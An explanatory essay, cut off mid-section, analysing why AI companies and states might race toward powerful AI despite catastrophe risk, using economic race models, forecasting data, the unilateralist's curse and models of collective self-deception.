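# Wrong beliefs, costs to others or different values: why AI developers may race with too much catastrophe risk

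## Three reasons a developer may take too much risk

In an AI race, companies or states hurry the development of artificial intelligence because each wants to get ahead of the others or fears falling behind. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the judgements of 272 experts, lists this competition as a risk because developers in a hurry are more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta compete for commercial leadership. States, mainly the United States and China, compete for power. Here, "developer" means any company or state in the race.

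*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why winning the race looks so valuable. Artificial general intelligence would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence, which might follow soon after, would be far more capable, and some people believe that the first country to build it could dominate the world. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Washington to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence yet, and they worry that the United States could provoke a race by acting as if one had already begun.

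People have long feared losing an arms race or stumbling from one into a war. A newer fear is that humans will lose control of AI systems altogether, in which case it matters little who came first. Catastrophe risk is the probability that AI development causes a disaster that ruins or kills most people, including the developers. Developers can't escape such a disaster the way a factory owner who poisons a river can avoid the harm by living upstream.

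### Why speed can cost safety

Speed and safety conflict partly because they require the same chips. In the economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), competing AI companies divide their computing power among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them less likely to do harm. Computing power used for capability research is therefore unavailable for serving customers or safety research.

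The other part is the time available for safety research. Suppose that this research moves at a steady pace however fast capabilities grow. A developer that reaches a dangerous level of capability after 18 months instead of 30 then has 12 fewer months of safety research to protect it. In Gan's illustrative numbers, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the same conflict by comparing the leading company's capability with a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate. There is no danger while capability is below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any moment, and a bigger gap may make disaster more likely but never less. People in the field use "pacing" to mean deliberately letting the threshold catch up.

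Slowing down can also increase risk. A dangerous system already in use stays dangerous every month, so a developer that stays longer at a risky level of capability runs that risk for longer. In Gan's model, if developers learn nothing about safety in the extra months, slowing down only adds exposure. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar point about real proposals for a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He objects to the pause proposed in 2023 because the models of the day were too weak to learn much from, so there was no good answer to what developers should do with the time. Amodei thinks this has changed, because current models show how alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend) goes right and wrong, and an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Whether speed makes development less safe therefore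 depends on whether developers could use the extra time to reduce the risk. If they could not, nobody has a reason to slow down and there is no excess speed to explain.

### Developers who name the danger and carry on

Amodei, who heads a company that builds AI about as fast as anyone, calls building it too fast "reckless" in an essay. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that on a single Saturday in September 2026, the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace of development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes warnings from before Sam Altman headed OpenAI and Elon Musk founded xAI, two companies in the race. Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Musk called AI a fundamental risk to human civilisation. Some insiders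 also estimate the probability of catastrophe, such as the researcher in CBS News' report *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

Insiders usually cite competition as their reason for going on despite the risk. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down. It describes every company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

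That answer is probably true, but it leaves most of the question open. Competitive pressure explains why a developer wants to move fast, not why the prospect of ruin doesn't outweigh that desire. There are at least three possible reasons. The developer may think the next step is safer than the evidence supports. It may have the probability right, but most of the damage would fall on other people. Or it may judge both the odds and the damage correctly and still mind less than others would, because it tolerates more risk or cares about different things.

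### A race among teams that know the odds

Wrong beliefs are the most natural explanation to suspect, so it is useful to see how much risk developers in a race may take without them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a small mathematical model of an AI race that later researchers still extend and dispute.

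Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and some maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0, no precautions, and 1, complete safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Taking fewer precautions therefore raises a team's score, but also raises the chance of disaster if it wins.

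A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is a number between 0 and 1 that Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), who built on the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's victory as just as bad as disaster.

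Now take n teams, none of which knows anybody's capability, and let one of them think about shaving a sliver ε off its safety. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. Against that, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has just made disaster more likely by ε. Cutting stops being worthwhile when the two sides balance, which happens at

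s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if that figure comes out above 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity at its maximum of 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams the figure is 80 percent. Go back to two teams and halve the enmity, and both choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team knows exactly how much danger goes with each level of safety and does the best it can given what the others do. This assumption rules out misperceived risk, meaning an estimate of catastrophe risk that differs from what the available evidence supports. The even chance of disaster in their model therefore comes from the competition and from what the teams care about.

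The paper's best-known result, from Armstrong and colleagues, is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about who is ahead. In the two-team example, letting each team see both teams' capabilities raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader that can see a rival close behind knows how much safety it must give up to stay in front. The result doesn't show what happens when developers learn that the technology is more dangerous than they thought, because the teams know how dangerous it is in every version of the model.

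The model is dated in other respects. Each team decides once and can't watch its rivals and adjust, which is why Fudenberg and Koh class the model as static. Armstrong and colleagues also thought that researchers in 2013 were close to the case of total ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers today can try out whatever their rivals deploy, although the AI systems a company keeps internal may be well ahead of the ones it sells.

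In the model, enmity represents a team's values (what it counts as a gain or a loss, and how much weight it gives each). It is a rough stand-in because it combines hostility and financial considerations in one number. Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as hostility, which teams could reduce by building trust. Bova and colleagues add that a team might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because coming first isn't much of an advantage, or because the disaster threatens a wider economy that the team cares about.

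Later models reach similar results in different ways. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states and finds a range of conditions, labeled "preemption", where a race is the only stable outcome even if both states accept that it will probably end in catastrophe, because each fears the other's lead more. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) also starts from players who all hold the same correct beliefs, but then lets them disagree about how much safety a given investment produces. A player who thinks it produces a lot believes that a small investment is enough to make disaster unlikely. If that player is wrong, this is misperceived risk, which the 2013 model does not include.

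### Too much by whose standard?

Whether a developer takes too much risk depends on the benchmark. The word "reckless" leaves the benchmark unstated, and people who argue about whether AI companies are reckless often use different ones. There are at least three.

One benchmark for how fast a developer should go is its own informed interest, meaning the speed it would choose if it knew everything the available evidence supports but still counted only its own gains and losses and valued them in its own way. A developer that goes faster than this is making a mistake by its own standards and has reason to welcome correction.

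Another standard is the developers' joint interest, meaning the choice that would be best for all of them. The two-team race shows how much this can differ from informed self-interest. Each team does the best it can for itself at s = 0.5, but its expected payoff is only 0.25, because it has an even chance of winning and its AI has an even chance of working. If both teams chose full safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.5. Neither team can recover the difference by being careful alone.

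The most demanding benchmark is the interest of everyone affected, including future people. Developers could fall short of it even if they agreed perfectly among themselves. In Gan's model, three racing companies face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which falls to 6 percent under the common rule that is best for them. (Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not as estimates.) Gan distinguishes this 6 percent from a social optimum because the calculation leaves out losses beyond the companies' own stakes. Fudenberg and Koh make the same simplification. In their model, a company loses only its future profits in a disaster, and they remark that companies would find it easier to hold back if they counted any of the wider losses.

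Each wider benchmark usually calls for more caution than the last, but it doesn't have to, because outsiders also gain from AI and some of them can't wait. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and anyone in that position loses by delay. Gan's joint benchmark leaves out the benefit to customers as well as the harm to bystanders. Counting future people gives a strong reason for more caution, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. People with different values disagree about how much weight those lives deserve, and someone who gives them none may accept a risk that someone who counts them in full would find monstrous.

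### The decision rule

All three explanations fit into one simple rule. Imagine a developer considering a faster step: releasing a model before the tests are finished, say, or moving chips from safety research to capability research. It takes the step if

gain > added risk it believes in × loss it counts.

The right-hand side is the developer's estimate of the expected loss. For example, a 2 percent chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 2.

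The rule counts only the catastrophe risk that this step adds, not the total. Suppose a developer thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if it holds its present pace and 20.2 percent if it speeds up. In an interview it would quote the 20 percent, which makes speeding up sound insane, but it would base its decision on the added 0.2 percentage points. This partly explains why some people name large risks and carry on. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Musk takes part in the race believing that it would happen without him. Someone who believes that will think his own addition to the danger is small, however large the danger. He may be wrong. Every developer can also reason this way, so ten of them could each add a little risk and together add a lot.

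A developer's gain from speed, the left-hand side of the rule, includes whatever it avoids by not falling behind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) gives three reasons for continuing: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and building it safely is possible. The first two are claims about the gain. The third is a claim about the risk, which is the term that would have to change for Anthropic to stop. Amodei adds that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that building powerful AI safely was not possible.

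The loss a developer counts depends on how much of the damage it takes into account and how bad it considers that damage to be. Economists call the damage that falls on others and is left out an externality. Risk tolerance is how large a chance of loss someone will accept for a given gain when the probabilities are agreed. It doesn't fit neatly into a rule that only multiplies probability by loss, because a cautious developer would refuse some gambles that the rule allows and a bold one would accept some that it rules out. Risk tolerance still belongs with values, because better evidence about the probability wouldn't remove the difference between the two developers.

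Each cause can be defined by an experiment, even if nobody can run it. The experiment starts with a developer that has chosen a step some benchmark forbids, and changes one thing about the developer while holding the rest fixed. Misperceived risk was a cause if the developer would refuse the step once its estimate of the added risk was replaced with the one the evidence supports. The externality was a cause if the developer would refuse once it counted all the costs that fall on others, with its risk estimate unchanged. Its values were the cause if it would refuse after a change only in how heavily it weighs the loss or how much risk it will tolerate.

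A developer's mistaken belief doesn't always cause it to take too much risk. Suppose a step offers a gain of 1 and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, so the developer should take the step only if the added risk is below about 1 percent. If the true added risk is 2 percent and the developer believes it is 1.5 percent, it still refuses. Errors can also make developers too cautious, and correcting them would speed those developers up.

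A developer's beliefs can be checked against the evidence, and its count of costs can be checked for omissions. There is no comparable standard for how much a loss should matter, or at least none that the parties accept. "Correcting" a developer's valuation can therefore only mean replacing it with the one built into the benchmark, and a developer that doesn't share the benchmark will deny that this is a correction.

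The experiment also holds the rivals' behavior fixed, which is a limitation because a developer's gain from a step depends on what the others will do. Fudenberg and Koh found that only racing is stable when the danger is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and both are possible in between. In that middle range, two companies with the same beliefs, stakes and values might race or pace depending on what each expects the other to do. Changing every developer at once can have a larger or smaller effect than changing only one.

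### Three developers, one choice

Suppose everyone affected values the gain from a faster step at 1 and the loss from a catastrophe at 100. If the true added risk of catastrophe is 2 percent, the expected loss is 2. That is twice the gain, so nobody should take the step, but three developers take it anyway.

| Developer | Added risk it believes in | Loss it counts | Expected loss as it reckons | What would stop it |
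|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimates the danger | 0.2% | 100 | 0.2 | Correcting its belief |
| Bears a tenth of the loss | 2% | 10 | 0.2 | Making it count the whole loss |
| Values the whole loss at 10 | 2% | 10 | 0.2 | Changing its valuation |

Each developer compares a gain of 1 with an expected loss of 0.2 and goes ahead. The change in the last column raises its expected loss to 2, so it stops. The other two changes have no effect because they address problems that developer doesn't have. For example, more evidence about the risk wouldn't stop the developer that bears a tenth of the loss, because it already believes the risk is 2 percent.

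Only the developer that underestimates the danger is acting against its own interests, as it would see them if it knew the real risk. The other two take too much risk when judged by the interests of everyone affected, and they might agree with that judgment and carry on anyway.

The identification problem is that several causes can lead to the same conduct. If three developers take the same step equally readily for different reasons, an outside observer can't tell from the step alone which developer has which reason.

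### When one correction is not enough

Real developers are unlikely to have only one of these reasons. A fourth developer believes the added risk is 0.8 percent and counts only 40 of the 100, because the other 60 falls on people it doesn't consider. Its expected loss is 0.8 percent of 40, or 0.32, so it takes the step.

If the developer corrects only its belief, it expects a loss of 2 percent of 40, which is 0.8. That is still below 1, so it still takes the step. If it instead counts the whole loss but still believes the risk is 0.8 percent, the expected loss is again 0.8, and it goes ahead. It stops only if it both has the right belief and counts the whole loss, which raises the expected loss to 2.

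The developer's expected loss is the probability it assigns to catastrophe multiplied by the loss it counts, so two moderate shortfalls combine into a large one. The expected loss would have to be a little more than three times as large to change this developer's mind. Correcting either shortfall alone multiplies it by two and a half, which is too little, but correcting both multiplies it by more than six. Under the strict test, neither misperceived risk nor the externality is a cause on its own, but the two together are. The definition has to allow for joint causes, because otherwise it would imply that nothing was wrong with this developer.

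It also makes no sense to ask how much of the fault belongs to the wrong belief and how much to the costs to others, because the answer depends on which you fix first. If you fix the belief first, nothing changes, and all the improvement then seems to come from fixing the costs. In the other order, it seems to come from fixing the belief. Gan finds the same problem with a different pair of forces. The contest effect is the private reward for speed that comes from taking the prize away from rivals, which adds nothing to the total. The hazard externality is the part of the catastrophe risk added by one company's speed that everyone else bears. Removing the contest effect first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, close to the 6 percent under the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first cuts it to 33 percent, which leaves only about 39 percent of the whole reduction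 for the contest effect. Gan reports both orders and their average.

In other cases, either of two changes can be enough on its own. In the two-team race with enmity at 1, both teams choose full safety if enmity falls to 0. They also do so if enmity stays at 1 but each team counts the other's payoff as well as its own, because the prize is then worth the same whoever wins it. The fourth developer needs two changes, so if it took the step despite excellent evidence about the danger, it would be wrong to conclude that its beliefs had never been a problem.

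## Wrong beliefs about the probability of catastrophe

Before blaming a developer's beliefs, one has to know that they are wrong, which is hard when the disaster has never happened. Arguments about AI risk often confuse four situations: events contradict the developer's estimate, the evidence doesn't support it, other informed people disagree with it, or the developer is unsure. The term "misperceived risk" refers only to the second.

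If a forecaster gives rain a 10 percent chance and it rains, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong, because it should rain on one such day in ten. Errors in probabilities show up only over many forecasts. In 2022 a tournament collected predictions from 169 people, some of them experts in the risks concerned and others "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later compared the predictions with what happened. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. On its own that could be bad luck. But across four questions about AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent. That looks more like a mistake,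 although four questions about one technology aren't four independent tests.

Nobody can keep a score like this for catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends grading forecasters on AI questions that resolve within six to 24 months, then giving more weight to the accurate ones. This is sensible, but it hasn't helped with estimating the risk of catastrophe so far. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved and their estimates of long-run risk.

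Being unsure isn't a mistake either. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 percent or 19 percent should act as if it were 10 percent, and 10 percent may be what the evidence supports. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts about AI came from experts disagreeing with each other. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

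### Somebody is wrong, but who?

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe vary widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports how 1,321 AI researchers answered a survey question about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent.

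If the two groups have the same evidence, and that evidence supports anything like a single number, at least one group is badly wrong, and possibly both, but the gap between their estimates doesn't show which. The groups could also disagree without either having reasoned badly. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) cites Robert Aumann's theorem that ideally rational people can't disagree if they start from the same beliefs and know each other's estimates and rationality. Real people start from different beliefs, and the evidence about an unprecedented event may be too thin to bring them together. It is therefore easier to show that a developer misperceives the risk when it has ignored something specific, such as a failed safety test, than when its estimate is merely at the low end of a survey.

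*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Their ignorance may make them complacent, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about AI safety, so the same pattern could appear even if the reading changed nobody's mind.

Asking AI models does not settle the disagreement either. Kauk put the survey question to 241 of them. Their median answer was 10 percent, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models agree more than people do, but Kauk thinks this is probably because they repeat what people have written, including the published surveys. A developer that checks its estimate against a chatbot's is mostly checking it against an imprecise version of human opinion.

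Some apparent disagreements about the danger of AI are really about how fast it will progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a mid-2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked experts about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate for 2100 was 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10 percent if it is rapid. Two people could accept both figures and still quote very different risks because they expect different rates of progress. A developer needs to know how much risk its own next step adds, which neither figure measures.

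### Too much fear

A developer that overestimates the danger would speed up if corrected, and Fudenberg and Koh's model shows how this could undo a slowdown. Suppose two equally advanced companies would see their profits grow by 10 percent a year if both raced, and by 5 percent a year if both kept pace with safety research. Keeping pace is better for them only if racing carries a risk of disaster of at least 5 percent a year, enough to cancel the extra growth. If both believe the risk is 6 percent, they have a shared reason to hold back, but they lose it if they then learn that the risk is 4 percent. The rest of the world might still want them to hold back, since a disaster would do it far more harm than the loss of two companies' profits.

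Forecasters evidently make large mistakes in both directions, so the case that developers underestimate catastrophe risk has to rest on something particular to developers. The tournament forecasters underestimated AI progress, and if fast progress is dangerous, they may have underestimated the danger too. But they overestimated progress in other technologies. For example, machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

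### The most optimistic developer sets the pace

One possible cause is selection, which can produce underestimates even if nobody is biased. Suppose five developers each estimate the risk added by the same step. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. The mean of the five estimates will usually be close to the truth, but the lowest will be about 1.16 standard deviations below it on average. A standard deviation is roughly the size of a typical error.

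Suppose the true added risk is 2 percent and the standard deviation of the developers' estimates is 1 percentage point. The most optimistic of the five will then, on average, estimate the risk at about 0.84 percent. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 100, as before, the step is worth taking only if the risk is below 1 percent. So the most optimistic developer will typically take the step, even though the true risk is too high for anyone to take it.

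Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, every agent cares only about the common good and acts if it estimates that the action is worthwhile. A single developer would wrongly take the step in the example 16 percent of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one takes it is 58 percent. One of their historical cases is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought them there, but it took only one landowner, who thought in 1859 that a few "could do little harm".

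A race makes the curse worse because the most mistaken developer influences the speed of all the others. Four developers with accurate beliefs might hold back if they were the only ones, but once a fifth goes ahead, they have a rival to catch up with.

The size of the effect depends on how independent the errors are. AI developers hire from each other and read the same research, so they probably share many of their mistakes. If three-quarters of the variation in their errors were common to all five, the most optimistic developer's estimate would on average be only about 0.58 standard deviations below the truth. The shared error would remain, and could push all five estimates too low or too high.

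Developers could also allow for the unilateralist's curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse mainly affects agents who ignore their own fallibility, and objects to treating it as a flaw in collective action as such. Bostrom and colleagues largely agree. They compare it to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value, so a sensible bidder bids less than its own estimate. Likewise, a developer that is alone in thinking a step safe should consider whether the others have noticed a danger it missed. In an AI race, though, it may never learn that it is alone, because rivals who privately think the step too dangerous may take it anyway for fear of losing.

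Another reply, *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, disputes that the curse is harmful overall. It points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their advice to conform. Many advances came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. This argument works for inventions whose failures people survive and correct, but it's weak for catastrophe, because any historical record of bold experiments comes from a world in which none of them destroyed everyone.

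A more serious doubt is whether optimism about safety determines which developer goes fastest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe harms the winner and loser equally. The harm cancels out when each player compares moving now with letting a rival move first, so players race however large the catastrophe would be. If that is right, the developer most afraid of losing goes fastest, and it might be more worried about AI than anyone else.

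### Founders and their plans

Selection can also produce overconfidence inside a single company. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) shows that a rational person who picks the most promising of several actions tends to pick one whose chances he has overestimated. Suppose a founder considers five equally good plans for making AI safe, judges each with some error, and chooses the one that looks best. On average, the founder will overestimate that plan by the same 1.16 standard deviations, even without vanity or rivals.

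People make a related mistake when they ignore the plans that nobody tried. *Investment strategy and selection bias* (Jehiel, 2018) studies investors who judge a new project by the results of past projects that looked similar. They see results only from projects that went ahead because someone else had found a good sign in them. The investors therefore expect too much of new projects and invest too much.

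These arguments explain why a founder would be more optimistic than an outsider with the same information, but not how much more optimistic. A founder could overrate the company's safety plan and still estimate a higher risk of catastrophe than most AI researchers do, because founders of AI companies think powerful AI is coming sooner.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on self-deception

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In an online supplement, *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they discuss why anyone would build it if it would kill them too.

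They grant that incentives are part of the answer, since a researcher may think that another company would build the AI anyway, and the pay is superb. But they don't think this is the main reason at most companies. They put more weight on ordinary human failings. People grow used to terrible risks, become attached to hopeful ideas, and say alarming things without really believing them. They also say that the people who took the danger seriously didn't start AI companies.

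Their best evidence on habituation comes from medicine. In the 1950s, anaesthesia killed between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000, and the rate stayed there for more than two decades. Then a simple set of monitoring standards helped cut it about a hundredfold. Anaesthetists had known the death rate all along but had wrongly treated it as irreducible. An AI developer who has got used to a 10 percent risk could make the same mistake. It could estimate the total risk correctly but assume that all of it is inherent to the technology, when more care would remove most of it.

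Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI companies with bridge engineers, who aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. This comparison is weaker evidence of wrong beliefs, because an engineer who insists on 1 in 100,000 and a developer who accepts 1 in 10 may both estimate their risks correctly. The developer may accept more risk because it expects a much larger gain, because others would bear most of the loss, or because it minds the loss less.

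Some people state a large risk without acting as if they believe it. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, what people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they expect to happen can all differ. In 2015, calling AI a threat to the world could win a founder attention and funding, and the threat was too remote to frighten anyone. They use Bryan Caplan's phrase "missing mood" to describe a speaker predicting the end of the world without showing grief or horror.

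People sometimes act on a lower estimate of a danger than the one they state, as when they put off a medical test. A developer may likewise say 20 percent in interviews but make decisions as if the probability were 0.2 percent, and if so, it should be counted among the developers that underestimate the danger. But a developer's calm is poor evidence that it doesn't believe its stated figure, because it would sound just as calm if it believed the figure and thought that stopping would change nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares also argued in 2025 that people who sincerely feared both superintelligence and a Chinese victory would at least raise the idea of a treaty. That argument is now somewhat weaker, because the heads of the leading labs have since called publicly for a slower pace.

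The book's explanation also depends on how dangerous AI really is. If the evidence supports near-certain death, a developer who says 20 percent is deluded, and that much self-deception needs explaining. But if the evidence supports about 20 percent, the same developer is right about the probability, and something else must explain why they race. Someone who rejects the book's estimate therefore has much less reason to accept its account of developers' psychology.

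### Do the historical examples show it?

Yudkowsky and Soares support their account with a list of brilliant people whose projects ended in disaster. Anyone who searches history for such people will find them, but the search leaves out everyone who was just as bold, ignored just as many warnings and avoided disaster. The list can therefore show that many of the people involved in disasters were overconfident, but not how often overconfidence leads to disaster, which is what we would need to know about AI developers.

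The cases are also less alike than the list suggests:

- Max Valier, a rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded. He may have known the danger and accepted it, which would be risk tolerance.
- Isaac Newton poisoned himself with mercury during his experiments in alchemy. That counts as self-deception only if he had evidence of the danger and dismissed it.
- Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and a smoker, disputed that the evidence showed cigarettes to cause lung cancer. Colon cancer killed him, and the disease is 39 percent more common among long-term smokers than among people who don't smoke. Taken at face value, that figure gives only about a 28 percent chance that smoking caused a given smoker's case.
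- Napoleon lost half a million soldiers in Russia. He certainly misjudged the campaign, but he survived it, and most of the cost fell on other people.

Thomas Midgley is the best example. He insisted that the lead he worked with was safe and gave himself lead poisoning, so his own error harmed him. Linus Pauling was a great scientist who kept believing in huge doses of vitamin C against the evidence, though his isn't a case of self-destruction. Thomas Edison, who paid an engineer to electrocute dogs to discredit a competitor's wiring, hardly belongs on the list.

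Even one example like Midgley's refutes the common argument that AI can't be very dangerous because its builders would never risk their own lives. But the examples don't show that self-deception explains the race better than incentives do, because most of the people on the list had both strong incentives and illusions. Showing that would take cases in which people with the same incentives but different beliefs behaved differently.

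### When others' denial makes the truth more painful

Incentives and self-deception can both be part of the explanation, because incentives can shape what people believe. *Wishful Thinking*, a theoretical economics paper, treats an overly optimistic belief as a tradeoff between feeling good now and making worse decisions. On this view, people deceive themselves most when the belief is very comforting and their own mistakes do them little harm.

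Experiments support the basic idea. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) reviews studies in which people received news about how their IQ ranked against others' and took good news more fully into account than bad. The bias disappeared when the experimenters assigned the ranks at random, so that the ranks no longer reflected on anyone. Some people paid to avoid learning their score.

Bénabou models how denial spreads through a group. The members work on a joint project and all receive the same news about whether it is sound. Each then chooses whether to carry on or stop. While they wait for the result, they enjoy good prospects and suffer from bad ones. After bad news, a member can accept it and stop, or deny it and carry on.

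Suppose a group has five members. Each member who carries on adds 0.2 to everyone's payoff if the project is sound and subtracts 0.2 if it isn't, so if all five carry on, each ends up with 1 or −1. A member who stops contributes nothing. Carrying on takes 0.1 in effort, and the feeling of anticipation is worth a quarter of the payoff a member expects. Now suppose the news about the project is bad. A member in denial expects 1, but by carrying on he will lose 0.1 in effort and 0.2 as his share of the damage he does.

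| What the other four do | Payoff expected if he faces the facts | Payoff expected in denial | Comfort from denial | Cost of denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face the facts and stop | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Deny them and carry on | −0.8 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

If the others stop, the truth isn't so bad, and denial does him more harm than its comfort is worth. If the others carry on, they will inflict a loss of 0.8 on him whatever he does. Not knowing this is now worth 0.45 to him, so he joins them in denial. A group therefore stays in whichever state it starts in, realism or denial. A member working alone would bear the whole loss from his mistake, so denial would lose him 1.10 in exchange for comfort worth 0.25. Bénabou proves that in some cases a person who would never deceive himself when alone would always do so in a group.

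In this model, denial spreads only because one member's denial harms the others, which makes the truth harder for them to bear. Members don't copy or learn from each other. When others' optimism helps, as it might in a sports team, the truth becomes easier to bear, so denial by some members discourages it in others. Worse news makes a member's own mistake more harmful, which discourages denial, but it also makes it more painful to know what the others are doing, which encourages denial. When the members' fates are closely tied, the second effect can be stronger, and a group that had been facing the facts can start to deny them.

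Bénabou expects collective denial in ventures with new and complex technology, a likely profit, a small chance of disaster and few ways out, and AI developers fit this description well. A developer that accepts the worst about AI also has to accept that its rivals may kill everyone even if it stops. He also predicts that denial will spread down a hierarchy, because employees suffer more from a leader's mistakes than the leader does from theirs. But Bénabou wasn't writing about AI, and his model leaves out the prize for beating rivals, which may be enough to drive a race by itself.

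The best real-world evidence comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Bénabou cites a study of managers who packaged mortgages into securities. They were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries, and they were slower to sell as prices fell. The managers seem to have believed in the market themselves, since people who knew it would crash and were only passing the losses to others wouldn't have put their own money into it. It is less clear whether the business caused this belief, because people who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to enter it.

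### Is that a wrong belief or an externality?

A developer in denial of this kind has a false belief, which it holds partly because of the harm that others do. If one applies the counterfactual definition at the moment of decision, the cause is clearly misperceived risk. If the member in denial had the right belief and nothing else changed, he would expect to lose by carrying on, so he would stop. If he instead kept the false belief but counted the damage to the other four, he would carry on, because he would think the project is sound and see no damage to count.

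This answer holds only if the denial is complete. In Bénabou's main version, members know that they tend to discount bad news, so they keep some doubt about the project. A member who still gave the bad case a one-in-five chance would stop if he had to count the others' losses as well as his own, even with no new evidence. Correcting his belief would also be enough to make him stop.

One can also apply the test earlier, before the member has decided whether to accept the news. Suppose he knows that he will have to pay for the damage his persistence does to the other four, which comes to 0.8. His loss from denial then rises from 0.30 to 1.10, far more than the 0.45 of comfort it brings, so he accepts the news and stops. Having to pay for the damage corrects his belief without giving him any new information. At this earlier point, then, the externality was also a cause of his persistence, acting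 through his belief.

However, higher stakes don't always improve people's judgement. *Priors and Desires* models people whose beliefs lean towards whatever would benefit them. When an outcome becomes worse for them, they may think it less likely, and the paper shows that harsher punishment could therefore encourage crime. A developer facing a huge penalty for a disaster might study the danger more honestly or find it even harder to believe in.

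## Costs that fall on others

A developer with accurate beliefs can still take too much risk if other people bear part of the cost. Suppose three equally strong developers are racing. A catastrophe would cost each of them 10 and everyone outside the race 970 in total. One developer is considering a step that adds 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. The step is worth 0.40 to it. Of this, 0.05 is new value, because its product starts earning sooner, and the other 0.35 is business it takes from its two rivals.

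| Whose interest | Gain from the step | Expected loss | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own | 0.40 | 0.10 | Yes |
| The three developers' joint interest | 0.05 | 0.30 | No |
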